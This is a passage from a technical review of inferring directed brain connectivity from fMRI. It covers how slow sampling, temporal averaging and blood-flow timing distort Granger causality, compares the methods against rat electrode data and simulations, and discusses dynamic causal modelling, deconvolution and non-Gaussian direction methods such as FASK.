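Experiments with faster scanning support the same conclusion. Lin, Ahveninen and colleagues (2014), in *Increasing fMRI Sampling Rate Improves Granger Causality Estimates*, recorded BOLD signals every 100 milliseconds while volunteers performed a simple task that involved seeing and moving. Granger estimates improved significantly when the sampling rate was 20 times higher. Lin and colleagues judged the estimates against the causal relations expected for the task, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with directly measured connections.

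### Black spots and sweet spots

Barnett and Seth studied how the chance of detecting a real link depends on the sampling interval. In their main example, one region drives another after a fixed delay of 30 milliseconds, and each region's activity fades with a time constant of 5 or 6 milliseconds. They solved the model mathematically, then checked the results on 10,000 simulated 8-second recordings.

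Once the sampling interval exceeds a link's causal delay, Granger causality decays exponentially and the chance of detecting the link drops sharply. Typical fMRI sampling intervals are far longer than this delay.

When the sampling interval is shorter than the delay, sampling faster does not always make a link easier to detect. Barnett and Seth found "black spots", intervals at which a link is hard or impossible to detect, particularly between half the delay and the full delay. With a 30-millisecond delay and measurements every 22 milliseconds, the next value of the driven region depends mainly on the driver's activity about 8 milliseconds before the latest measurement. That moment falls between two samples, and the driver's activity changes too quickly for either sample to give a good estimate of it. At an interval of 15 or 30 milliseconds, the driver is sampled at the moment that matters.

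Detection is also easiest at certain sampling intervals, called "sweet spots". For a recording of fixed length, the best interval was well below the delay but not the shortest possible. If we sample every millisecond, a region's own past predicts its next value almost perfectly, so the driver adds little. The regression also needs about 30 lags to cover the delay, so it has many more coefficients to estimate.

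Barnett and Seth recommend trying several sampling rates. They suspect that real brains, with their many different delays, would have less distinct black spots and sweet spots than their model. Their advice is useful for electrical recordings, which often contain more than 1,000 measurements a second. fMRI researchers don't have this choice, because every practical TR is longer than the delay.

Smoothing can also do more harm when sampling is slow, because even a minimum-phase filter can change F for predictions more than one step ahead. Suppose X keeps 80% of its activity at each step and drives Y with a weight of 0.4, but Y has no memory of its own. F from X to Y is then 0.27 for predictions one step ahead and 0.16 for two steps ahead. If we smooth Y so that its readout also keeps 80% of its value at each step, the one-step F stays at 0.27 but the two-step F rises to 0.37.

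A scanner with a TR of 2 seconds can only test predictions at least 2 seconds ahead, and many neural steps happen in that time. Barnett and Seth warn that the HRF could distort the size of neural influences even if we could record the BOLD signal continuously. With continuous recording, though, a minimum-phase HRF could not create a false link.

### Averaging over blocks

Temporal averaging uses every value, but it discards their order within each block. Gong and colleagues derived what happens when the blocks are long. Take the original equation, xₜ = Axₜ₋₁ + eₜ, and average both sides over a block of k steps. The left side becomes the block's mean, x̄. On the right side, the mean of xₜ₋₁ covers the same block moved back by one step. The two blocks share all but one of their values, so their means differ only by the difference between two single values, divided by k. When k is large, we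 can ignore this and write

x̄ ≈ Ax̄ + ē

where ē is the mean of the inputs. Moving the terms in x̄ to one side gives

x̄ ≈ (I − A)⁻¹ē

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Time has dropped out. X used to influence Y one step later, but now the mean of X and the mean of Y within the same block both depend on the same averaged inputs.

For the two-region example without feedback, the formula gives

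X̄ ≈ 5ē

Ȳ ≈ 10ē + 5ū

where ē and ū are now the mean inputs to X and to Y. The same-time correlation between the two averages is 0.89, compared with 0.51 for single values. It is higher because most of the delayed effect of X on Y falls within the same block as its cause. With blocks of 2 seconds the correlation is already 0.85.

We can rewrite the result as Ȳ ≈ 2X̄ + 5ū. The coefficient of 2 is the long-run effect of X on Y. If we held X one unit higher indefinitely, Y would gain 0.4 at each step and keep 80% of its earlier gain, so it would settle 2 units higher. We could also fit the equation in the other direction, as X̄ = 0.4Ȳ + noise. If the inputs are Gaussian, both equations fit the averages equally well, and we need other evidence to decide that X drives Y.

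Non-Gaussian inputs can reveal the direction of a causal link in principle. *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Temporally Aggregated I.I.D. Data* (Fan, Gong and Zhang, 2024) shows why this is difficult in practice. Sums of many independent inputs approach a Gaussian distribution, so averaging quickly removes the non-Gaussian features that would have revealed the direction.

Shorter blocks preserve some of the time order because the last few steps of one block influence the first few steps of the next. A Granger test with one lag on 2-second averages of the example gives an F of 0.02 from X to Y, about 10,000 times the value for single measurements taken every 2 seconds. But it also gives a false F of 0.003 from Y to X. Both values shrink as the blocks grow longer.

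Averaging can make a delayed effect look simultaneous with its cause. Fan and colleagues trace this point to the economists Franklin Fisher in 1970 and Clive Granger in 1988, and give the example of ice cream sales. Hot weather leads people to buy ice cream a little later, but when daily average temperature is compared with total daily sales, the effect appears to have no delay. People rarely get the direction wrong here because they know that ice cream sales don't heat the air, but neuroscientists comparing two brain regions often have no such knowledge.

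### When the system is nonlinear

The formula for long blocks depends on linearity. If Y is proportional to X at each step, the mean of Y is proportional to the mean of X. This no longer holds if, for example, Y equals the square of X. The mean of X is 0 whether X stays at 0 throughout a block or alternates evenly between 1 and −1, but the mean of Y is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the mean of X doesn't determine the mean of Y.

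Averaging can also make an intermediate region seem irrelevant. Suppose X switches Y on and off, so that Y stays at 0 when X is off and alternates between 1 and −1 when X is on. Z responds to the square of Y. The mean of Y is 0 in every block, so Y appears unconnected to X or Z, while the mean of X predicts the mean of Z perfectly. A researcher would conclude that X acts directly on Z, although it affects Z only through Y.

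Fan and colleagues worked out which three-variable patterns can lose their independence relations when the variables are averaged over time. In a chain, where X drives Y and Y drives Z, fixing the value of Y at each step makes X and Z independent, but fixing only the average of Y generally does not. The same is true of a fork, where Y drives both X and Z. In a collider, where X and Z are independent and both drive Y, the averages of X and Z remain independent even if the system is nonlinear.

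A chain or fork can survive averaging even if some of its links are nonlinear. In the chain, for example, it can be enough for Z to depend linearly on Y, because the average of Y then contains everything about Y that affects the average of Z, however irregular the link from X to Y is.

Similar conditions apply to averages over things other than time. *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data* (2026) studies measurements that pool gene activity from many cells. A causal relation between two genes can be recovered from the pooled data if the pooled quantities follow an equation of the same general form as the one within each cell.

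## What happened when fMRI inferences were checked against known wiring?

Equations show what can go wrong with a slow readout, but to learn how often this happens in a scanner, researchers need cases in which they already know which region drives which. Electrodes inside the brain can supply a few such cases. Most other tests use simulated brains, whose wiring the researchers choose.

### Rats with absence seizures

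David, Guillemain and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying Neural Drivers with Functional MRI*, ran what they believed was the first test of fMRI connectivity methods against electrode recordings. They used rats bred to have absence seizures, in which the animal stops moving for about 20 seconds while rhythmic electrical discharges spread through its brain. Earlier recordings had traced the discharges to a patch of the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. In unpublished experiments, numbing that patch with a nerve toxin suppressed the discharges. This is better evidence than timing alone that the patch causes them.

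The team scanned six rats with a TR of 3 seconds and implanted electrodes in five others. The scans used an iron-based contrast agent to measure blood volume instead of the BOLD signal, but blood volume also lags neural activity by seconds. The comparison covered three regions: the source in the cortex; the thalamus, which relays signals to and from the cortex; and the striatum, which helps control movement.

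In the electrode recordings, the average spike peaked in the cortex 5.5 milliseconds before the thalamus and 10 milliseconds before the striatum, though in one of the five rats the thalamus peaked 2.2 milliseconds before the cortex. The blood responses did not show this order. The cortex had by far the slowest response, with a width of 21 seconds at half its peak, compared with 7 seconds in the thalamus and 8.5 in the striatum. David and colleagues attributed the difference to a near-breakdown of the feedback in the cortex that normally lets blood flow limit how much the vessels widen.

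They then computed Granger causality in both directions for each pair of regions and subtracted one F value from the other. They did this for the raw signals and again after deconvolution, which tries to remove the effect of each region's blood response. The electrode results in the table come from a separate measure of directed coupling.

| Pair | Raw fMRI signals | After deconvolution | Electrodes |
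|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex and striatum | Striatum drives cortex (0.047) | Cortex drives striatum (0.017) | Cortex drives striatum |
| Cortex and thalamus | No direction (0.000) | Cortex drives thalamus (0.032) | Cortex drives thalamus |
| Striatum and thalamus | Striatum drives thalamus (0.011) | Striatum drives thalamus (0.010) | No consistent direction |

On the raw signals, the striatum looked like the driver of the whole network. After deconvolution, the same test correctly identified the cortex as the driver. Dynamic causal modelling also identified the cortex.

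Differences between the blood responses must have contributed to the error, because the noise and the TR were the same before and after deconvolution. The result is still compatible with the theory that smoothing alone does no harm, since these scans were also noisy and slow.

The corrected graph still had a link from striatum to thalamus, almost the same size as before, that the electrodes did not confirm. In two of the six rats, the best single dynamic causal model also had the striatum as the driver, although in one of them its advantage was not significant. The cortex was the favored driver in every rat only when David and colleagues pooled all the models that shared a driver.

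In the fitted model, the cortex's neural response preceded the others by about 1.5 seconds, 150 times the 10-millisecond lead that its spikes had over those in the striatum. David and colleagues point out that a seizure takes about 1.5 seconds to spread from the cortex to other regions in electrode recordings. Their model, which did not include conduction delays between regions, recovered the order in which the regions joined the seizure. That order happened to match the order of the individual spikes. fMRI would have much less to detect if regions exchanged fast signals without this slow spread.

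The study shows that a Granger test can get the direction of influence wrong in a living brain, and that correcting for the blood response can fix the error. It can't show how common such errors are, since it covers one network in a few animals with abnormal blood regulation, and David and colleagues chose the three regions partly because their blood responses differed.

### Maps that follow the blood vessels

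The errors in a much larger study of people had a different source. Webb and colleagues, in *BOLD Granger Causality Reflects Vascular Anatomy*, analyzed resting scans of 1,240 people. They paired 264 hubs of known brain networks with 7,266 small regions covering the gray matter, which gave about 1.9 million pairs. For each pair, they tested whether Granger causality was consistently larger in one direction than the other.

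It was for 26,602 pairs, or 1.4% of the total. When Webb and colleagues split the sample into two groups of 620 people, all but four of these pairs pointed the same way in both groups. However, they had selected the pairs using both groups together, which made agreement more likely. Across all 1.9 million pairs, the two groups' results had a correlation of 0.30, which is modest but far above chance.

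In the reproducible part of the results, the regions fell into nearly a single order, from "sources" that predicted other regions to "sinks" that other regions predicted. Sources lay near the large arteries at the base of the brain, and sinks near the large veins at its edges. Hubs for vision, movement and attention all had significant links to much the same places, although each belongs to a different network. This pattern did not look like neural wiring. It recurred in 80 people scanned every 0.72 seconds, both at rest and during seven tasks, and in one man whom the team scanned 100 times in three weeks, half the time at rest and half while he watched cartoons.

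Webb and colleagues think the cause is the movement of the blood itself. A fluctuation in blood oxygen reaches some regions before others and then moves toward the veins over several seconds, so the signal near an artery helps predict the later signal near a vein. A perfect estimate of every region's HRF would not remove this effect, because the fluctuation is not a response to local neurons. Several standard ways of cleaning the data did not remove it either.

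This evidence is indirect because Webb and colleagues had no recordings of neural activity, and their vessel maps came from a different, older group of people. They acknowledge that regional differences in the HRF might explain some of the pattern, though they consider this less likely. Under either explanation, the main pattern in the Granger maps comes from blood vessels, not neurons.

The major vessels are in roughly the same places in everyone, so they can cause similar errors across people. A reproducible result is therefore not necessarily trustworthy here, though researchers often treat it as such. Scanning more people reduces random error, but it makes a shared error look more significant.

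### Simulated brains with known wiring

Smith, Miller and colleagues (2011) published the most influential comparison of methods on simulated data, *Network modelling methods for FMRI*. They generated neural activity in networks of known structure, passed it through a model of the blood response and added noise. They then tested 38 methods under 28 conditions, each with 50 simulated people.

The neural delay was about 50 milliseconds. *Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI time series* (Sanchez-Romero, Ramsey and colleagues, 2019) explains that this is toward the upper end of real delays and that Smith and colleagues chose it to give methods based on time lags a favorable test. The timing of the blood response varied between regions with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, ten times the neural delay. A typical simulated scan lasted ten minutes, with one measurement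 every 3 seconds (the TR), for a total of 200.

Methods based on time lags, including Granger causality, performed very poorly. Several methods that ignore time order were good at finding which regions were linked. These included partial correlation, which measures how much two regions vary together after accounting for all the others, and Bayesian network methods, which search for a graph that explains which regions become independent when others are held fixed. *Searching Multiregression Dynamic Models of Resting-State fMRI Networks Using Integer Programming* (2015) reports a later test in which two Bayesian network methods found about 75% of the true links and a newer method found about 90%.

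Finding the direction of a link was harder than detecting the link, and methods that were good at one were often worse at the other. Bayesian network methods detected links well but did badly on direction. Patel's τ, which was only moderately good at detecting links, did comparatively well on direction. Smith and colleagues called it "reasonably successful", but Sanchez-Romero and colleagues concluded that none of the 38 methods was useful for determining direction.

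The most damaging problem that Smith and colleagues simulated was inaccurate borders between regions, which has nothing to do with timing. They advise great caution about any result that relies on regions taken from an anatomical atlas.

Their simulations have limits too. Only 2 of the 28 conditions included feedback loops, which can keep a link visible at a slow sampling rate. *Identifying effective connectivity parameters in simulated fMRI* raises the broader objection that a simulation contains only the kind of interaction its designers put in. If a method is designed to detect a different kind, its failure in the simulation is weak evidence of how it would perform on a real brain.

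### Finding direction without time order

Later methods did much better on simulations of this type, in part by using more data. Within months, Ramsey, Hanson and Glymour (2011) replied to Smith and colleagues in *Multi-subject search correctly identifies causal connections and most causal directions*. They showed that a search combining data from several simulated people could find the links and most of their directions.

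Sanchez-Romero and colleagues used the same simulator with a TR of 1.2 seconds and joined ten scans, which gave them 5,000 measurements instead of 200. On average across all their simulations, including networks with feedback, several methods drew arrows that were right more than 80% of the time. Two new methods also found more than 80% of the true arrows.

Both new methods use the shape of the signals' distribution instead of their order in time. Suppose X drives Y, and each region also receives occasional bursts of input from elsewhere. A burst in X tends to reach Y, but a burst that starts in Y does not reach X, so Y is active without X more often than X is active without Y. Because this asymmetry exists within a single measurement, the methods don't need a scanner fast enough to catch the delay between X and Y.

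Methods that rely on asymmetry in the signals need bursts of activity that outlast the smoothing. In this simulator, the external input to each region stayed on for an average of 2.5 seconds and off for 10 seconds, so individual bursts remained visible in the BOLD signal. If the inputs changed every few milliseconds, smoothing would make the signals nearly Gaussian and remove the asymmetry. The choice of filter also matters. Sanchez-Romero and colleagues replaced the filter that Smith and colleagues had used because it made the signals more Gaussian, which put these methods at a disadvantage.

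*Directed functional connectivity using dynamic graphical models* tests another method that relies on same-time relationships but lets their strength change during the scan. When the blood responses of linked regions were offset by 0.4 to 0.8 seconds, the method still detected the true direction 72% to 77% of the time. Larger offsets made it miss more directions but not reverse more of them, and a missing direction is usually less harmful than a reversed one for someone who plans to act on the graph.

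The 2011 benchmark is now close to solved. *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural network to predict how the signals change in continuous time while learning which regions influence which. On 27 of the simulations, its average AUROC was 0.96. AUROC is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen true link above a randomly chosen absent one, so guessing gives 0.5. The average AUPRC, which penalizes false links near the top of the ranking more heavily, was 0.90.

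A method can have a high AUROC without getting directions right. In a network of five regions with five one-way links, a method that found every link but guessed each direction at random would have an AUROC of 0.83 and an AUPRC of about 0.6. Sun and colleagues' AUPRC is well above 0.6, so their method probably gets most directions right.

It is uncertain how well this would carry over to real scans. The method assumes that each region's rate of change is the sum of its own dynamics and the influences of other regions. The simulator generates its hidden neural activity from an equation of the same general form, so the benchmark favors the method. Pooling data from many people has a similar weakness: it works well when errors vary randomly from person to person, but Webb and colleagues' maps suggest that real scans also contain errors that everyone shares.

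### How much difference in blood timing is too much?

Bielczyk, Llera and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of hemodynamic variability and signal mixing*, looked for the point at which differences in blood timing make the inferred direction unreliable. They simulated a strong link from one region to another with a delay of 50 milliseconds, then correlated the first region's signal with the second region's signal one measurement later and one measurement earlier. If the correlation with the later measurement is larger, the first region appears to lead.

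The test gave the right direction in 90% of cases when the TR was 0.7 seconds and the two regions' blood responses peaked at the same time. When the driving region's response peaked about 0.22 seconds later than the other's, the success rate fell below 50%. Real differences can easily be larger. Bielczyk and colleagues cite evidence that peak times differ by around 0.4 seconds even between layers of the same patch of cortex.

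Shortening the sampling interval (TR) to 0.1 seconds made almost no difference, because the slower blood response in the driving region had shifted the whole correlation curve toward the wrong direction. Faster sampling only measured the same shifted curve in more detail.

Bielczyk and colleagues apply the limit of about 0.2 seconds to all lag-based methods, including Granger causality. Their simulation does not support such a broad claim, because it tested lagged correlation, which ignores how well a region's own past predicts its next value. In theory, Granger causality can work despite much larger differences in peak time if noise is low and sampling is fast. Ordinary scans rarely meet those conditions, so the limit is a better guide for them, though still a rough one.

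Correlations without a time lag were much less sensitive to the blood response. In another simulation, Bielczyk and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish two four-region networks that differed in one connection, using only the correlations between regions. When the background activity was white noise, the classifier did about as well with BOLD signals as with neural activity. Keeping only one measurement every 3 seconds from a ten-minute recording hardly reduced its accuracy.

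Slowly varying background activity was more harmful, because the blood response does not filter it out. Bielczyk and colleagues argue that badly drawn regions add noise of this kind, which agrees with Smith and colleagues' finding about inaccurate borders. The classifier also had an easier task than a neuroscientist does, because it learned from hundreds of labeled examples of two known networks. Its success shows that the correlations contain information about the wiring, but not that anyone could work out an unknown network from them.

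### Comparing conditions instead of drawing maps

Wen and colleagues found that the Granger value from fMRI rises with the neural influence. They defend using the method to compare conditions, but not to establish that a link exists, and they accept that significance tests cannot rule out false links.

They ran 100 simulated experiments for each situation in the table, varying the strength of the neural influence within each experiment. They counted a true positive when the Granger value for one direction correlated significantly with neural influence in that direction, and a false positive when it correlated significantly with influence in the opposite direction. The simulated scans had a TR of 2 seconds and a noise level of 20%.

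| Simulated regions | True positives | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| One-way influence, equal blood timing | 95% | 1% |
| Two-way influence, equal blood timing | 50% | 0.5% |
| Two-way influence, unequal blood timing | 27.5% | 8% |
| The same, after correcting the timing | 37% | 2% |

In the third row, the difference in blood timing between the two regions varied randomly across experiments with a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds. About one detection in four had the wrong direction. Correcting the timing reduced this to about one in twenty, but left more than 60% of real changes undetected. The correction also assumed that researchers knew the timing difference exactly. In practice they have to estimate it, for example by asking people to hold their breath and measuring how quickly the signal changes in each region.

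The argument works best for one person performing two tasks in the same scanner. The blood vessels are the same in both tasks, so much of the vascular error should be similar and have little effect on the comparison. The argument is weaker for comparisons between patients and healthy people, whose blood vessels may differ. Even in one person, two tasks can produce different blood timing in the same region. Thompson and colleagues found that stronger BOLD responses can begin earlier, so a task that activated one region more strongly could change the Granger value without any change in neural influence.

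Wen and colleagues also cite two of their own experiments. In one, stronger Granger influence from a network that directs attention to one that responds to unexpected events was associated with better performance, and stronger influence in the opposite direction with worse performance. They had predicted both results from existing theories of attention. A purely vascular error would not obviously produce this pattern, so it is some evidence that the Granger values reflected neural activity. But the pattern only links those values to behavior, and does not confirm the direction of any particular connection.

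### Faster scanning

The strongest experimental evidence for fast fMRI comes from Lin and colleagues. In their task, 23 volunteers saw a flickering checkerboard on one side of a screen and pressed a button with the hand on that side. Signals should therefore have traveled mainly from the visual cortex toward regions that plan and carry out movement.

With a measurement every 100 milliseconds, the dominant direction ran from the visual cortex to all four other regions in both hemispheres, as expected. When Lin and colleagues kept only one measurement every half second, one of these eight links remained significant at the 5% level. With one measurement every 1 or 2 seconds, none did. Interpolating the missing values helped only a little, so the benefit of faster sampling did not come merely from having more data points. Conventional scans of 13 people, with one measurement every 2 seconds,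 also did not show the link from visual to motor cortex.

These results depend on comparing the two directions. At 100 milliseconds, every individual Granger value was highly significant, including the one from motor cortex back to visual cortex. Drawing an arrow for each significant value would have connected every pair of regions in both directions.

The timing of the blood responses also helped to produce the expected answer. The BOLD signal began to rise about 0.6 seconds after the stimulus in the visual cortex and about 1.2 seconds after in the motor cortex. But people pressed the button in less than 0.4 seconds on average, so the motor cortex must have become active before then. The neural delay must therefore have been shorter than the gap of nearly 0.6 seconds between the BOLD signals, and blood vessels probably caused some of that gap. In this task, both the neural and vascular delays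 made the visual signal rise first, so the experiment could not distinguish them. In the rats with seizures, the two delays had opposite effects on the order of the signals, and the Granger test on the raw signals failed.

This helps to reconcile Lin and colleagues' results with those of Bielczyk and colleagues, who found no benefit from faster sampling. Faster scanning makes the order of the BOLD signals easier to detect, but cannot show whether that order comes from neurons or from vessels. Webb and colleagues found that the artery-to-vein pattern was stronger in their faster scans. A short TR is therefore most useful when researchers have separate evidence about each region's blood timing.

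### When less blood accompanies more activity

All these tests concern the timing of the blood signal. Research that TUM announced in 2025 raises doubts about its sign, because a stronger signal often seemed to accompany lower oxygen consumption. Similarly, in the rat study, blood volume in the striatum fell during seizures even though the electrodes recorded seizure discharges there.

A signal that is always inverted does not affect Granger causality, because multiplying a series by −1 leaves the size of every prediction error, and therefore F, unchanged. The inversion does affect any conclusion about whether one region excites or inhibits another.

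A region whose signal rises with neural activity in one task and falls with it in another would cause more trouble. No single HRF could describe such a region, so deconvolution with a fixed HRF would recover its activity with the wrong sign in one of the tasks. Comparisons between tasks would also be less reliable, because the readout would have changed along with the neural activity. The 40% figure is still disputed, so nobody knows how many published comparisons this affects.

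## Can a model of the readout recover the hidden links?

Researchers who know how a readout distorts hidden activity can try to infer that activity from the recording. With fMRI, some model the blood response explicitly. Others look for signs of causal direction that do not depend on time order, or work out which fast networks could have produced the slow data.

### Fitting the neurons and the blood together

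Dynamic causal modelling (DCM), which Karl Friston and colleagues introduced in 2003, starts from a proposed network and calculates the fMRI signal that this network would produce. A researcher supplies BOLD signals from a handful of regions, the times at which each stimulus appeared, and one or more candidate networks. The neural part of the model is

dx/dt = (A + u₁B⁽¹⁾ + u₂B⁽²⁾ + …)x + Cu

where x lists the activity of the regions and u lists the experimental inputs, such as whether a picture is on the screen. A contains the strengths of the links between regions, now expressed as rates per second. C contains the direct effect of each input on each region. Each B matrix contains the changes that one input makes to the links, for example when attention strengthens a connection. *Comparing Dynamic Causal Models using AIC, BIC and Free Energy* describes the B values as usually the ones of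 greatest interest.

A second set of equations converts the activity x of each region into its BOLD signal y:

ds/dt = x − κs − γ(f − 1)

df/dt = s

τ dv/dt = f − v^(1/α)

τ dq/dt = f E(f)/E₀ − v^(1/α) q/v

y = V₀[k₁(1 − q) + k₂(1 − q/v) + k₃(1 − v)]

Neural activity raises a signal s that widens the blood vessels and increases blood flow f. The signal fades at rate κ, and the γ term pushes it back down when flow exceeds its resting level of 1. Blood volume v grows when more blood flows in than out, and α describes how stiff the vessels are. The amount of oxygen-poor hemoglobin, q, depends on how much blood arrives, how much oxygen the tissue extracts (E) and how quickly the blood leaves. At rest f, v and q are all 1, so y is zero. V₀ is the resting share of the tissue that blood occupies, and the k values depend partly on the scanner.

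DCM fits the neural and blood parameters together, and each region can have its own blood response. Because the equations run in continuous time, they predict the signal at whatever moments the scanner records it. But the method requires many assumptions, which it expresses as prior distributions over the parameters.

### What response sizes can reveal

The neural equation shows how the size of a response can carry information that its timing has lost. Suppose a picture activates region X directly, a sound activates region Y directly, and activity in both regions fades at a rate of 1 per second. A single link connects the regions, with a strength of 0.5. If each stimulus stays on for long enough, the activity settles at these levels:

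| Network | X during picture | Y during picture | X during sound | Y during sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X drives Y | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Y drives X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The levels last as long as the stimulus, so even a scanner with a TR of 3 seconds can measure them. A slow or weak blood response in one region would change the timing or height of its BOLD signal but would not make a real response disappear. The researcher can therefore infer the direction of the link by seeing which regions respond to each stimulus.

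This works because the experimenter controls the stimuli and knows where they enter the network. If the only stimulus is a picture, and we don't know which region it reaches first, we can no longer infer the link's direction from the levels. A picture that drives Y with a strength of 0.5, combined with a link of strength 2 from Y to X, also gives levels of 1 in X and 0.5 in Y. The two networks then differ only briefly, when the picture appears and disappears, and differences in blood timing can hide this. Resting scans are even harder to interpret, since nobody controls the input.

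Claims that attention strengthens a link need similar care. If attention raises Y's response to the picture from 0.5 to 0.8, it may have strengthened the link from X to Y or activated Y directly. An experiment can separate these explanations by also varying attention with no picture on the screen. X is then inactive, so strengthening the link would not raise Y, but direct activation still would.

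### Comparing candidate networks

DCM compares networks by their model evidence, which is the probability of the data under each network after averaging over all the parameter values that the prior allows:

p(y | m) = ∫ p(y | θ, m) p(θ | m) dθ

Here m is the network and θ its parameters. A Bayes factor is the ratio of two networks' evidence. If the networks were equally plausible beforehand, a Bayes factor of 20 gives the one with more evidence a probability of about 95%.

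The averaging penalizes unnecessary links. Suppose the data yield an estimate of a link's strength with a standard error of 0.2. One model fixes the strength at 0, and the other gives it a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the estimate is 0.8, the evidence favors the model with the link by a factor of about 430. If the estimate is 0.1, the evidence favors the model without the link by a factor of 4.5. The model with the link can match that estimate exactly, but it spreads most of its prior probability over strengths far from 0.1.

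For a full DCM the integral is too hard to calculate, so the software maximizes a quantity called the negative free energy, which approximates the logarithm of the evidence from below. Fitting each network takes time, and the number of possible networks grows very quickly with the number of regions. Three regions have 6 possible one-way links and so 64 networks. Eight regions have 56 possible links and about 72 quadrillion networks, not counting the choices of where the stimuli enter. *Post-hoc selection of dynamic causal models* examines a faster approximation that fits one large model and uses it to estimate the evidence for smaller ones, so that researchers can search much larger sets.

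### The dispute over DCM

*Causal Modelling and Brain Connectivity in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Friston, 2009) is the best-known defense of DCM. Friston argued that Granger causality tests for dependencies among the data, but "data cannot cause data". Hidden brain states cause the data, so a causal analysis needs a model of those states. Friston also objected that blood responses differ between regions, that Granger tests usually assume linear relationships, and that they don't account for experimental inputs. He added that pathways run in both directions between all brain areas, so a model with no connection is the wrong baseline. Researchers instead want to know whether a connection changes with the task.

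The objection about experimental inputs is valid, as the example with the picture and the sound shows. The objection about blood responses needs qualification, because different HRFs do not by themselves create false Granger links if they are minimum-phase and the recording is fast and free of noise. The objection about the baseline also applies to DCM studies that compare networks with and without a link.

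Friston relied heavily on the rat epilepsy study, in which DCM identified the source of the seizures. Granger causality also identified it once the researchers had removed the blood response, so the study supports modelling that response more than it supports DCM. Friston answered that the researchers could remove the response only because they had electrical recordings of the seizures, which ordinary fMRI studies lack.

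Alard Roebroeck and colleagues summarized Friston's 2009 article as advising against Granger causality in fMRI. Friston (2011) denied in *Dynamic causal modeling and Granger causality* that he had meant this, and apologized for a "superficial and dismissive treatment" of the method.

*Critical comments on dynamic causal modelling* (Lohmann, Erfurth and colleagues, 2012) questioned how DCM selects models and whether anyone has validated its results. Model evidence ranks only the candidates a researcher has chosen, so it cannot show that they are all wrong. If a hidden region drives both X and Y, but every candidate network contains only X and Y, the evidence may overwhelmingly favor a link that does not exist.

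Friston, Daunizeau and Stephan (2013) replied in *Model selection and gobbledygook*, and Lohmann and colleagues answered that a debate about DCM's validity was long overdue. Friston had already offered a partial defense in 2009, arguing that having to state hypotheses in advance can be a good thing, although it demands more prior knowledge. That argument is persuasive for a narrow question, such as which of two well-established connections attention strengthens, but much less so when researchers use DCM to discover an unknown network.

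Opinion in the field was mixed. In an informal exchange that Poldrack (2013) posted online, one researcher found the theory mostly reasonable but distrusted its use in fMRI, especially by "people who just punch the button in SPM". The same researcher thought Lohmann and colleagues had described many of the problems well and was unimpressed by the reply.

DCM remains difficult to validate. The influential simulations by Smith and colleagues cannot test it fairly because, as Bielczyk and colleagues note, the simulations used DCM's own equations to generate the data. A good score would show only that DCM works when its assumptions are true.

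### Estimating the blood response from the signal alone

Deconvolution is easier during a task, because the stimulus times help to estimate each region's HRF. At rest there are no stimulus times, so researchers use blind deconvolution, which estimates both the HRF and the neural activity from the BOLD signal.

Wu and colleagues assume that large peaks in a resting signal are responses to brief bursts of neural activity. Their procedure finds the peaks that exceed a threshold and tries out a range of delays between burst and peak. For each delay it fits an HRF, starting from a standard shape and allowing small changes in its timing and width. It keeps the delay that leaves the smallest error, and then uses the fitted HRF to filter the signal:

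X̃(ω) = H*(ω)Y(ω) / (|H(ω)|² + |E(ω)|²)

Here ω is frequency, Y is the BOLD signal, H is the HRF, H* is its complex conjugate and E is the noise. This is the Wiener filter mentioned earlier, and the E term suppresses the frequencies where noise dominates.

On simulated data from 50 regions, deconvolution raised the sensitivity of Granger causality (the share of true links it found) from 20% to 30%, and its specificity (the share of absent links it correctly left out) from 88% to 94%. The resulting graph would still be poor. Fifty regions have 2,450 possible one-way links. If 60 of them were real, the test would find 18 of those and about 143 false ones. Without deconvolution, it would find 12 real links and about 287 false ones.

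Blind deconvolution also faces an ambiguity that more data cannot remove. If we move a region's neural activity one second later and its HRF one second earlier, the BOLD signal stays exactly the same, so we can't tell from the signal alone whether the region's neurons or its blood vessels were slow. Wu and colleagues' procedure resolves this by assuming the HRF has nearly the standard shape, and DCM resolves it with prior distributions and known stimulus times. An error of a few tenths of a second in the assumed timing is larger than most delays between neurons.

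Even knowing the HRF exactly may not be enough to recover the hidden links. *Variational Bayesian causal connectivity analysis for fMRI* presents a method that jointly estimates neural activity and the links between regions. Its simulations had two regions and one link, with neural delays of 5 to 300 milliseconds and TRs from 50 milliseconds to 2 seconds. In one set of simulations, both regions had the same HRF, the method used that exact HRF, and the noise was as strong as the signal. The method almost always identified the link's direction correctly when the TR was below 0.3 seconds, but not at longer TRs. With much less noise, it did poorly when the neural delay was short.

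The method does not model the steps that the scanner skips, so it can still infer a link's direction backwards. When the two regions had different HRFs, it performed poorly at every TR unless it received each region's true HRF.

### Direction from the shape of the signals

Sanchez-Romero and colleagues' two new methods, FASK and Two-Step, avoid much of this difficulty because they don't use time order. Both first estimate which pairs of regions are directly linked, using the relationships that remain after accounting for other regions, and then estimate the direction of each link.

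FASK calculates the correlation between X and Y twice, once over the moments when X is above its average and once over the moments when Y is above its average. If the first correlation is larger, FASK marks X as the driver of Y. When X drives Y, Y tends to be active at some moments when X is not, which lowers the second correlation. For example, if bursts of equal size reach each region independently 10% of the time, and Y also copies X, the correlation is 0.95 when X is high and 0.67 when Y is high. With Gaussian signals, the two correlations would be equal whichever region drove the other. FASK uses a separate test for links that run both ways.

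Two-Step relies instead on the assumption that the inputs to different regions are independent. Subtracting the correct influences of other regions from a region's signal leaves only that region's own input, so Two-Step searches for the link strengths that make the leftovers as independent as possible. It can use signals with any non-Gaussian distribution, while FASK needs lopsided ones, with high values more extreme than low ones or the reverse.

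Sanchez-Romero and colleagues compared these methods with others on 18 small simulated networks with feedback. Precision is the share of reported arrows that are correct, and recall is the share of true arrows that a method finds.

| Method | Uses time lags? | Precision of arrows | Recall of arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granger causality | Yes | Lower, with many false two-way links | Good |
| Autoregression with a permutation test | Yes | Lower, with many false two-way links | Good |
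| GlobalMIT | Yes | Good | Low |
| GIMME | Yes, with same-time links | Poor | Poor |
| FASK and Two-Step | No | Above 80% | Above 80% |

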